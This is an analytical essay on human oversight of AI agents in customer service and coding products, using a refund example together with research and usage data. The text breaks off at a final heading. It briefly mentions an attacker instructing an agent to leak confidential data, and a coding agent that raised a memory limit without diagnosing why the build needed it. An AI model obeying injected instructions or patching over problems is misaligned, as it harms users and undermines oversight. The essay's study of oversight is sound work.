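# Human-in-the-Loop and Autonomous AI Agents in Customer-Facing Products

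## What it means to keep a person in the loop

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that can act as well as write text. It can call on other programs, known as tools, to run code, look up an order, issue a refund or send a message. Researchers have not agreed on where a chatbot ends and an agent begins. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued thirty widely used products without offering its own definition. Among other criteria, a product had to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and be able to change things in its surroundings, not just converse.

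An agent is customer-facing when a company's customers use it or talk to it. These customers did not build the agent and usually cannot inspect its work. One example is the agent behind the chat window on a shop's website. A coding tool is also customer-facing, strictly speaking, because programmers buy it from the company that makes it, but they can open the files and see what changed. When chat assistants and coding tools first spread, the person who asked for the work supervised it by reading it before using it. Companies now also run agents that answer customers and settle their cases, and it is much less clear who reads that work, or whether anyone does.

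With a human in the loop, a person must approve or complete the agent's work before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting, while a person watches and can step in. In end-to-end operation, the agent takes a task from request to finished result without a person checking along the way. Close supervision still seems to be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, which found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

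### A gate or a switch

In everyday use, "human in the loop" covers much more than the definition above. *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) found technology companies applying the phrase to an assistant that waits for instructions, an agent that hands over control when a website requires a password or card number, and a person who reviews finished work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to separate fields: aviation, where the person in the loop prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses help train the model. In the machine-learning sense, a company could claim to have a human in the loop if people labelled its training data, even if they never saw a customer's case.

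*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the picture of a loop with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process produces no output, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If the process produces its output anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is a switch and is on the loop. Baum and Laux point to a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto. The scale treats the move from level 5 to level 6 as one more step towards automation, but under the causal test the person goes from being a gate to being a switch, which is a different kind of role.

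For refunds, a gate and a switch might use the same screen, with an amount, a reason and two buttons. But if the employee is at lunch, a gate keeps the customer waiting for approval, while a switch lets the refund go out without it.

Corrections can also come after the event or before it. An employee who reads last week's transcripts can change how the agent handles future refunds, though it is too late to stop last week's. A manager who caps refunds at £50 shapes every later case without looking at any of them. Baum and Laux count both as forms of being on the loop, and call them asynchronous and anticipatory. Both are compatible with end-to-end operation, because a company can sample transcripts every Friday and set limits in advance without anyone seeing an individual case before it closes.

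Labels such as "human in the loop" describe actions more than products. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route. A service agent might need approval to issue a refund but not to change an address, so calling it "human in the loop" in a brochure could be accurate only for refunds.

Someone who clicks "approve" on every request is in the loop by the causal test, because nothing happens without the click. Baum and Laux don't count this as oversight, because they say an overseer must be prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene. They think a well-prepared person who can stop the system may protect people better than someone who approves each request perfunctorily. Experiments are needed to find out how often real reviewers catch errors.

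According to *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), many systems called "human-in-the-loop" are really "AI-in-the-loop", where the person makes the decisions and the AI supplies information or suggestions. An example is an employee who answers customers while consulting AI drafts. Good results from this arrangement are evidence about assisted employees, but much weaker evidence about an agent that runs the case and calls in an employee for exceptions.

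### Three people who could do the checking

Knowing that a person is in the loop is of little use without knowing which person. In customer-facing products, it can be the user who asked for the work, typically a programmer using a coding tool; the employee who stands between the AI and the customer; or the customer.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight. The person overseeing the system needs causal power (they can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it), self-control (they can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive) and fitting intentions (they want to reduce the risk). The paper focuses on high-risk uses of AI, but the conditions also apply fairly easily to decisions about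 refunds.

Programmers do well on most of these criteria. They can reject a change or undo it, they can run the code to see what it does, they know what they wanted, and they have to live with the result. They are weakest on attention. Mitchell and colleagues observe that a person who both uses and supervises an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging each step the agent takes towards it.

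An employee's ability to intervene depends on what the company provides. It can give the employee the authority to stop a refund, access to the order record and training in the refund policy, or only a queue of cases and a button to click. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that the person's mind wanders even when they intend to pay attention. Approving small refunds all day seems similar. The employer's targets also matter, because an employee whose pay depends on cases closed per hour has a reason to approve quickly.

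The customer is the worst placed to check the agent's work. Customers do know things that nobody else in the conversation knows, such as whether the parcel arrived broken. But they cannot see the order record that the agent read, may never have read the refund policy, and cannot correct a database or reverse a payment. They can complain, but that starts a separate process after the agent has already made a mistake. Nor can they be relied on to report errors in their favour, since a customer who receives £140 instead of £40 loses nothing by keeping quiet. Some will not know that they are dealing with an AI system. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of their 30 products, and the platforms sold to businesses generally leave disclosure to the business.

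Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and updated it on 20 May, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The January version distinguishes people who build agents into their own work from people who only interact with an organisation's agent, as customers do. It recommends training the first group, and telling the second that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, and which human to contact. But IMDA also says an organisation might make the second group responsible for double-checking all the information the agent provides. Customers who could look up the correct answer themselves would often not have needed to ask, so many may have nothing to check the agent's answer against. Mitchell and colleagues complain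 more generally that developers and deployers put the burden of oversight almost entirely on users and give them almost no help with it.

### Autonomy, capability and agency

How much checking an agent gets depends only partly on how good it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent performs its tasks, and from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and act on it, with "intention" taken broadly enough to apply to software. In practice, an agent's tools set the limits of its agency. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. One that has many tools but asks its user before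 continuing has more agency and less autonomy.

Feng and colleagues argue from this that autonomy is a design choice. The same model with the same refund tool can either draft a refund for an employee to send or send it itself. The company decides which, and neither option requires a more capable model. In HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, this choice is an ordinary setting. Staufer and colleagues report that Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but a business can change this when it sets up an agent. Agents that start automatically, such as when a record changes, can run in the background without approval. Across the business platforms in the index, a person typically works closely with the software while designing an agent, but the finished agent often runs with little or no human involvement.

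Capability limits which choices are sensible, but accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much checking an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation called READY in which two systems differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points when working alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Feng and colleagues do not fully separate what an agent can do alone from how much autonomy its design gives it. To find an agent's level of autonomy, they propose running it on test tasks without help, then adding human involvement round by round until it passes. An agent that passes alone gets the highest level. But this measures what the agent can do without a person, and its developer may have designed it to ask permission at every step. The design matters more to a company's customers than the test result.

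### One refund, five roles

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the user's role, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They define the user as whoever issues the initial request. With a coding tool, that is the programmer, who also controls the agent. In customer service, it is the customer, but only the company can edit the plan, pause the agent or approve a payment. Applying the roles to customer service therefore means putting a company employee in the user's place.

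Suppose a customer orders a kettle on 3 March, and it arrives on 20 March with a cracked base. On 10 April the customer asks in the shop's chat window for the £40 back. The shop refunds damaged goods for 30 days after delivery, and only 21 days have passed, so the claim is valid. But the agent counts from the order date, gets 38 days and treats the claim as too late.

An **operator** does the planning, and the agent helps on request. For example, an employee reads a customer's message, opens the order and asks the agent to draft a reply. The draft wrongly rejects the customer's claim, but nothing goes out until the employee sends it. The delivery date is on the same screen, so the employee can catch the error before the customer sees it and correct it with a few keystrokes.

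A **collaborator** shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. For example, the employee might look at the photograph of the cracked base while the agent checks the dates, and both add their findings to the same case notes. The employee can read all of the agent's work and stop any of its actions. An error by the agent still reaches the employee first, but it is in work the employee has handed over and may only skim.

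With the employee as **consultant**, the agent runs the case and asks for guidance, such as whether the shop will make an exception for a claim that is eight days late. The employee reads the question and perhaps a summary, and can pause the agent or request changes, but may not be able to edit its work directly. The employee is again the first to see the error, but it is now a premise of the question. An employee who correctly replies that the shop makes no exceptions still lets the mistake through.

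The agent contacts an **approver** only when it cannot continue or is about to do something consequential. It then issues a permission prompt, which asks for a yes or no before a particular action. If the agent had tried to refund £140, the employee could have read the amount and stopped the payment. Refusing a refund moves no money, so no prompt appears, and the customer is the first to see the error. Requiring approval only when money moves therefore lets the employee catch wrongful payments but not wrongful refusals, which protects the shop more than the customer.

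The shop could widen its rules to require approval for communications, which IMDA lists alongside payments as examples of irreversible actions. This would cover the refusal, but a chat agent sends communications all day, and having to approve each one would make the approver something like an operator again. Shops will feel pressure to require fewer approvals, not more. IMDA also describes a lighter arrangement in which only payments above a set amount need approval. Under a £50 limit, even a correct £40 refund would go out without any employee seeing it.

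An **observer** can read the agent's activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The switch stops everything the agent is doing for every customer, so no manager will press it because of one mistaken refusal over a kettle. The refusal reaches the customer before anyone reviews it, and someone may find the error in the log a week later or not at all.

The customer does not fit the observer's role either, because Feng and colleagues' observer cannot give the agent any input, and every message from the customer is input. The customer can object that the kettle came on 20 March, send a photograph, or ask for escalation, the transfer of the case to an employee. Any of these might correct the mistake, but only if the customer suspects that the agent counted from the wrong day and the shop has built an agent that can take the correction or pass the case on.

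### Evidence on removing the checker

Different sources provide different evidence about what happens when a company removes the employee from the loop. Theory can predict which tasks will suffer most, but not by how much. Usage records show how far people let agents run in practice, but we can't tell from them whether a programmer who stops reading every step is careless or has learned that the steps are usually fine. Experiments on reviewers provide more direct evidence because the researchers know where the mistakes are and can measure the catch rate, the share of mistakes that a reviewer stops. However, these experiments use artificial tasks.

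Tests with simulated customers run an agent through the same case many times and compare each result with a known right answer. They are good at exposing inconsistency, but their evidence about human behaviour is only as good as the simulation. Field experiments randomly assign real customers or employees to different arrangements, so they give the best evidence of cause and effect for the firm and task studied. Their results cover only the arrangements they compare, so a trial that gives employees AI drafts cannot show what happens when no employee is involved.

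Company figures cover far more conversations than any experiment, but the company decides what to count. For example, a resolution rate is the share of contacts that a company considers solved by the agent alone, which may include customers who gave up. Documented cases show that a failure can happen, but not how often, while court rulings settle who is legally responsible for it. The instructions that developers write for their models are evidence of what the developers intend the models to do when nobody is checking, but tests are needed to find out whether the models do it.

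## What theory predicts when the checker is removed

### Small errors over long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must be right for it to succeed, and an agent gets each step right with probability p. If errors at different steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 98% of steps right will complete a 20-step task about 67% of the time and a 100-step task about 13% of the time.

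If a reviewer catches 80% of the agent's errors and repairs them before the next step, the chance of a surviving error at each step falls from 2% to 0.4%. The 20-step task then succeeds 92% of the time, and the 100-step task succeeds 67% of the time, as often as the 20-step task did without a reviewer. Cutting the error rate to a fifth lets the agent take on tasks about five times as long with the same reliability.

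This helps explain how chat assistants and coding tools could succeed while the models inside them were unreliable, since users read and corrected the work before acting on it. Short runs also help. Most of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues studied ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and a ten-step run succeeds 82% of the time if each step has a 98% chance of success. By the same calculation, removing the reviewer lowers success only from 99% to 94% on a three-step task, but lowers it much more on a 20-step task.

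The formula treats every error as fatal, although a badly worded search may still turn up the right order. It also treats errors as independent, although one misunderstanding can cause several. In the kettle example, the agent counts from the order date, so it gets the count wrong, then the decision, then the message. If an agent always got either every step of a task right or every step wrong, being right on 98% of steps would mean completing 98% of tasks, whatever their length. So when errors cluster within a task, pⁿ underestimates the completion rate. Errors can also cluster across customers. An agent that misreads the refund rule may misread it for everyone whose parcel came late, so a shop could go weeks without a mistake and then make two hundred after a postal strike.

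An agent may also repair some of its own mistakes, for instance by rereading the order before it replies. If it repairs half of them, the error rate per step falls to 1%, and the 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time without a reviewer. The reviewer's contribution depends on which errors are left. If the reviewer still catches 80% of them, success rises to 96%. But the agent may have repaired only easy errors that the reviewer would have caught anyway. In that case the reviewer catches 60% of what remains, and success is 92%, the same as with a reviewer and no self-repair.

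All these figures assume the reviewer looks at every step. A reviewer who sees only the finished work has to find an error made perhaps fifteen steps earlier and hidden by later work that follows correctly from it.

### When a check is worth its cost

Reviewers also cost money. Let e be the share of cases in which the agent makes a mistake, c the reviewer's catch rate, L the average loss from a mistake that gets through, and h the cost of reviewing one case. On average, review saves e × c × L per case, so it pays when

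e × c × L > h

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2% of cases and each review costs $1.50. If a mistake costs $50, a reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes saves $0.80 per case on average, which is less than the review costs. If a mistake costs $500, the same reviewer saves $8 per case, well above the cost of the review. But a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of mistakes, a figure from a real experiment, saves $1.36 per case, so review loses money even when a mistake costs $500. The better reviewer breaks even when a mistake costs about $94, and the worse one at about $551.

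Review also stops paying for itself as agents improve. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes saves only $0.80 per case when a mistake costs $500. A company may then be right to stop reviewing, but its estimate of the average loss can leave out rare disasters. If one mistake in a thousand exposes customer records and costs $100,000, that alone adds $100 to L, and the company may not know such a mistake is possible until it happens.

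A company usually counts only its own losses. When the agent wrongly refuses the £40 refund for the kettle, the customer is £40 worse off and the shop is £40 better off, at least until the customer complains or shops elsewhere. On the shop's figures, reviewing refusals may never pay, however often the agent gets them wrong. If the inequality included the customer's loss, review could be worthwhile with the same agent and the same employee.

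### Why programmers and chat users can check cheaply

For a programmer, all the terms in the inequality are favourable. Tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should, can run in seconds after every change, so h is low and errors have less time to build up. A version history lets the programmer restore an earlier version of the files, which keeps L small if someone finds the mistake before the code goes into use. Expertise raises c because the programmer can also read the code and catch faults that no one thought to test for.

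Feng and colleagues recommend their most hands-on role, the operator, for high-stakes work that needs a lot of expertise. The inequality supports this because high stakes make L large and an expert reviewer is more likely to catch the mistake.

Someone who asks a chat assistant for a wedding speech would read it anyway, so checking it takes almost no extra effort, and the speech has no effect until they give it. Factual answers are harder to judge by reading. A person who asks about the dose of a medicine may not spot a wrong number, but they can still look at the packet before taking the pill. The gap between the answer and the action gives even a poor checker a second chance to catch the mistake.

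A customer who is refused a refund has no such gap, because the agent has already closed the case. To check the refusal rather than just read it, the customer would have to find the refund policy and work out where the agent went wrong, which could easily take half an hour for a £40 kettle. The company pays nothing for this kind of review and may favour it for that reason, but many customers will reasonably decide that it isn't worth their time.

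### People who only watch

The inequality uses a fixed catch rate. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, gives reasons to expect this rate to fall when a person's main job is to watch.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The main irony is that a designer who automates a job because people are unreliable still depends on a person for whatever the designer could not automate. That person watches the machinery and takes over or calls for help when it goes wrong.

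Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, Bainbridge writes that after about thirty minutes, even a highly motivated person can't pay proper attention to a display that hardly ever changes. Making the person keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy out readings without taking them in. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the effects of their decisions, and they forget what they don't use. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

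Someone taking over also needs to know what has just been happening. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has been watching passively and must suddenly act has no time to do this.

Bainbridge also argues that checking a computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for the operator, even with better training or more sleep. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to confirm that the decisions are good. The operator is too slow to check in real time that the computer is following its rules. If the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator also has no sound basis for overruling it.

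She recommended using automatic alarms to watch for rare events rather than going back to doing everything by hand, though someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. She also advised that operators practise, either by running the plant themselves for a short period in each shift or by using a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

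Automation can also cover some parts of a job and not others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), the paper behind the scale that Baum and Laux discuss, divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. They should choose these levels carefully, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

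In the kettle example, the agent gathers information by opening the order, analyses it by counting the days, chooses to refuse, and carries out the refusal by sending a message. If the shop requires an employee to approve only the choice, the agent has already miscounted the days before the employee is involved. As in the consultant's case, the employee receives the wrong count as a premise and can catch the mistake only by redoing work that the agent was supposed to save them.

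*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, treats routine performance and performance when the automation fails as separate outcomes. A company that wants to reduce an employee's role needs to measure both, because an agent's good routine performance can hide a steady decline in the employee's ability to help when it fails.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on two ways people rely too much on machines. Complacency, or monitoring the automation too little, occurs when people also have manual tasks that compete for their attention. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an imperfect decision aid. It produces omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not point it out, and commission errors, where a person follows bad advice. An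 employee who approves the kettle refusal because the agent recommended it makes a commission error.

The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, so an onboarding course is probably not enough. Automation bias also affected teams, so adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. If two reviewers each caught 80% of mistakes independently, only 4% would get past both. But if both trust the agent for the same reason, they will tend to miss the same mistakes. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute these effects to an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation, so a company may be able to reduce them by giving reviewers fewer competing tasks.

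### From control rooms to refund queues

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog post, applies the 1983 paper's theory to office work in which language-model agents do the job and a human operator monitors them. This is an argument by analogy, and some parts of the analogy fit much better than others.

The half-hour limit on attention fits an employee who watches the log of an agent that acts without waiting. It fits permission prompts less well, because prompts keep arriving and each one requires an answer. The remark about operators copying readings into logs may apply better to prompts, since an employee can click "approve" just as absent-mindedly. Handling refunds doesn't require a physical skill like steadying a plant, but it does require knowing the refund rules. An employee who sees only escalations gets the hardest cases without the easy ones that would have taught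 them those rules.

The "impossible task" is a poor fit for many customer-service jobs. A shop may install an agent because it is cheap and works at night, even if employees are just as good at counting days. An employee with the order on screen and a few minutes can judge a refund well, and most refunds can wait that long. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. She also thought that automation should shut itself down wherever this is simple and cheap. Unlike an aircraft in mid-air, a chat agent can stop and escalate the case. The employee who takes over still has to read the conversation, and stopping the agent doesn't retract messages it has already sent.

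Language-model agents may be harder to supervise than an industrial plant because their failures can be less obvious. "Automatic systems should fail obviously," Bainbridge wrote, and a program that crashes does so. But a model that has counted from the wrong date can write a refusal as polite and fluent as a correct one. Her advice to use automatic alarms still works for exact rules, since a few lines of code can count the days since delivery and flag the case. It's much harder to write an alarm that can tell whether a kettle's base was cracked by the courier or because the customer dropped it.

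She also wanted computers to decide by methods that a person can follow, even if those methods are less efficient, so that someone who disagrees can find the step where the disagreement starts. A fixed refund rule allows this. A language model can write out a reason for its decision, but the employee has to check whether it is true against the order record.

Complacency and automation bias probably transfer best, because they concern the person's attention more than the type of machine. But the experiments behind the 2010 review predate language-model agents, so they don't show how many mistaken refunds an employee would miss. Human-factors researchers also disagree about how well models of types and levels of automation describe people running complex real systems. The theory seems to justify a strong suspicion that reviewers will miss a lot, but estimating how much requires experiments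 with actual agents.

### Whether to require a person by default

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people increase as users give up control. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses which branch of the program to run; at the third, which tool to call; and at the fourth, as a multi-step agent, which tools to use, when, and whether to continue. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond limits set in advance. They count only this last level as fully autonomous, and object that such an agent could override human control altogether.

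Safety is the paper's main concern, partly because one failure can lead to others. If a malicious third party instructs an agent to leak confidential information, the attacker can use it to damage the user's reputation or finances and to pick further targets. The paper acknowledges that more autonomy can bring benefits as well as risks for some values. It favors semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control, and says their merits depend on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the task and the kind of human involvement.

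Mitchell and colleagues reached this view by collecting claims about agents from companies, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorting them by the values at stake. This is a good way to find kinds of harm that a company might overlook, but it doesn't produce accident rates, so it can't establish how much safer a supervised agent is than an unsupervised one doing the same work.

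Their conclusion also covers less of customer service than the title suggests. An agent with a fixed set of tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds is a multi-step agent on their scale, one level below the top, even if no employee ever sees a case. This is because their scale measures how much of the program the model controls, while Feng and colleagues' levels measure how involved the user is. The ban would therefore still allow a shop to automate refunds end to end, though the broader claim that giving up more control brings more risk would be a reason not to.

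The case against requiring human review by default is that it takes time and attention that could do more good elsewhere. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a shop handles 1,000 cases a day. A mistake would cost $500 in 100 of them and $50 in the rest. As before, the error rate is 2% and each review costs $1.50. If a reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, reviewing every case saves $1,520 a day and costs $1,500. Reviewing only the 100 expensive cases saves $800 and costs $150. If the volume of small cases lowers the reviewer's catch rate to 60%, reviewing everything loses $360 a day.

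Checking can even make the work worse. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse when a computer helped them, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Approvals also make customers wait. Feng and colleagues note that a fairly limited agent can work autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks.

Many shops could satisfy both sides by capping what the agent can spend, limiting its tools and sending only expensive or irreversible actions to an employee. The disagreement matters most for a new agent, whose error rate nobody knows yet. A default human check then has a benefit that the inequality leaves out, which is that it helps the shop learn how often the agent is wrong. A shop might have employees approve every refund for the first month, count the mistakes and then decide which cases still need approval.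 But the count will include only the mistakes the employees catch. If the agent is wrong in 2% of cases and the employees catch 13.6% of its mistakes, the shop will record an error rate of about 0.3% and may decide it is safe to stop checking.

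## Product and usage records from chat and coding tools

### From suggestions to finished changes

Programmers could use Copilot, the first popular AI coding assistant, without trusting it much. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, released a preview of it in June 2021. Copilot showed a suggested line or function in grey text and added it to the file only if the programmer pressed a key to accept it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, also left the decision to the user, who could paste its answer into an email, act on it or ignore it.

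Agent modes gave programmers actions to review as well as text. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, had an agent mode by early 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent, in February 2025. The programmer describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries to fix whatever fails. Some of these actions take effect immediately, so reviewing them afterwards may be too late. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original default as deliberately conservative, with a permission prompt before every file write and command.

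Besides answering permission prompts, programmers had to judge whether the agent was solving the right problem. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a Thoughtworks programmer with more than twenty years' experience describes several months of using agent modes in Cursor and two similar tools. Even in successful sessions, the programmer "intervened, corrected and steered all the time", and often decided not to keep the changes. When a build ran out of memory, the agent raised the memory limit instead of finding out why the build needed so much. Asked to move a website to a new framework, it tried to convert every component at once. A programmer who checked these actions only for danger would probably have approved them.

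In May 2025, OpenAI offered a cloud version of Codex, GitHub offered Copilot's coding agent and Google offered Jules, all coding agents that worked in the background. The programmer assigns a task, and the agent works on a separate copy of the code and returns a finished change. On GitHub the change arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge edits into the shared code. Because most mistakes affect only the copy, the programmer can review the result instead of approving each command. The programmer is still a gate by Baum and Laux's test, because the shared code doesn't change until someone accepts the edits. GitHub also kept a team's usual review rules in force and didn't let the person who assigned the task give the required approval.

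Programmers can also review the agent's plan. Jules showed one before changing any code. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can explore the code but can't edit it until the user approves a plan. A plan takes less time to read than fifty commands and is easy to change, though it can only describe what the agent expects to do.

### Agents that shop and browse

Chat products also began to take actions for users. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI trained it to ask for confirmation before significant steps, such as placing an order or sending an email. Operator handed control to the user to enter passwords and card details, and it required the user to keep watching on some sensitive sites, such as email. ChatGPT agent replaced Operator in July 2025 and kept most of this design. It asked for confirmation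 before purchases, required supervision for some tasks and refused others, such as bank transfers.

Someone who sends such an agent to buy a kettle checks the order just before paying, rather than approving each search. That is a good time to catch a wrong price or delivery address, but the confirmation won't show a cheaper kettle that the agent scrolled past. As with the employee who acts as a consultant, the user sees a question already shaped by the agent's earlier choices.

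These confirmations also depend on the model recognising that a step is significant. Claude Code's permission prompts, by contrast, come from the program around the model, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* notes that asking Claude in chat to change the mode doesn't work. Training a model to ask is more flexible, since OpenAI could not list every "buy" button on the web in advance, but a trained model can fail to ask. OpenAI has combined the two methods in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent can take over many approvals from the user, but the user still directly grants permission for Codex to operate other apps on their computer.

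### How people use the looser settings

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, studied how much freedom people give agents when the product lets them choose. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their own products. In the API data, it could see individual calls and their context but could not reliably link them into sessions. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records instead of inspecting them by hand, and checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

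Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in a single turn before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the user base and the end of holiday hobby projects may have contributed to the decline.

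The growth therefore reflects a small number of ambitious uses. For most people, turns still lasted less than a minute. Anthropic notes that the growth was smooth across model releases, while better models alone should have produced jumps. It infers that trust, harder tasks and product changes also contributed. Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can finish the same work in a shorter turn and a turn can run long when the agent is stuck.

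Anthropic's own staff also intervened less often, with the average falling from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per internal session between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This is some evidence that people can step in less without getting worse work. But these users work for the company that makes the product, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. The effect of stepping in less also can't be separated from the effects of better models and more practice.

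Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable with its turn lengths, because METR measures how long a task would take a human. METR's estimate is also for a 50% chance of success, in tests where failure has no real consequences. Programmers may check in more often than every five hours because they want a higher chance of success.

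### Human involvement in other companies' agents

On the public API, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may do more of the complex work.

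Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound. It checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. This happened partly because a transcript can contain a person's words even if that person isn't directing the agent, as when software moderates a user's message. In customer service, a classifier might likewise count the customer as the human involved because their complaint is in the transcript. But a company may have employees review the agent's work where Anthropic can't see it.

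The figure for irreversible actions also may not apply to customer service agents, because nearly half the tool calls came from software engineering and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 calls that read or edit files and one irreversible call, while a service agent looks up an order, looks up a policy and sends a refusal that can't be undone. Irreversible actions make up 0.5% of the first agent's calls and 33% of the second's. A sample of individual calls gives much more weight to the coding agent. Even at 0.8%, this sample contains about 8,000 irreversible actions, though Anthropic could not tell which actions in the sample were real and which were tests.

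### Why approvals fall while interruptions rise

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, which approves every action in advance, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Suppose Claude is about to edit the wrong file. A new user sees a permission prompt and can say no, so there is no need to interrupt. An experienced user with auto-approve on sees the edit happen and stops the agent. Both users may have made the same correction, but the experienced user made it after the edit had started. In coding work, this delay usually does little harm because the version history can usually restore the file.

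This explanation is plausible, but the data also fit others. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code started everyone with approvals on, so some people may have been changing a setting they never liked. The users at the two ends of the graph may also be different kinds of people. The graph covers only those who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out averaged about five a day. Some of these heavy users may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start.

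The two trends also don't show that the same people turn on auto-approve and interrupt the agent. The averages would look the same if some experienced users watched closely while others left the agent alone. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than preventing a mistake. In the study's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In others, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. That rate could be enough if the agent rarely goes wrong, but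 the study doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval before acting. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), a practitioner's essay, misreports this as Claude asking twice as often as users interrupt.

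When an agent stops to ask a question, its user again decides how the work continues, even without having watched it. This could make up for some loss of attention, but only when the agent detects a possible error in its own work. The agent in the kettle example detected no problem with its count of days. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### An automatic check becomes the default

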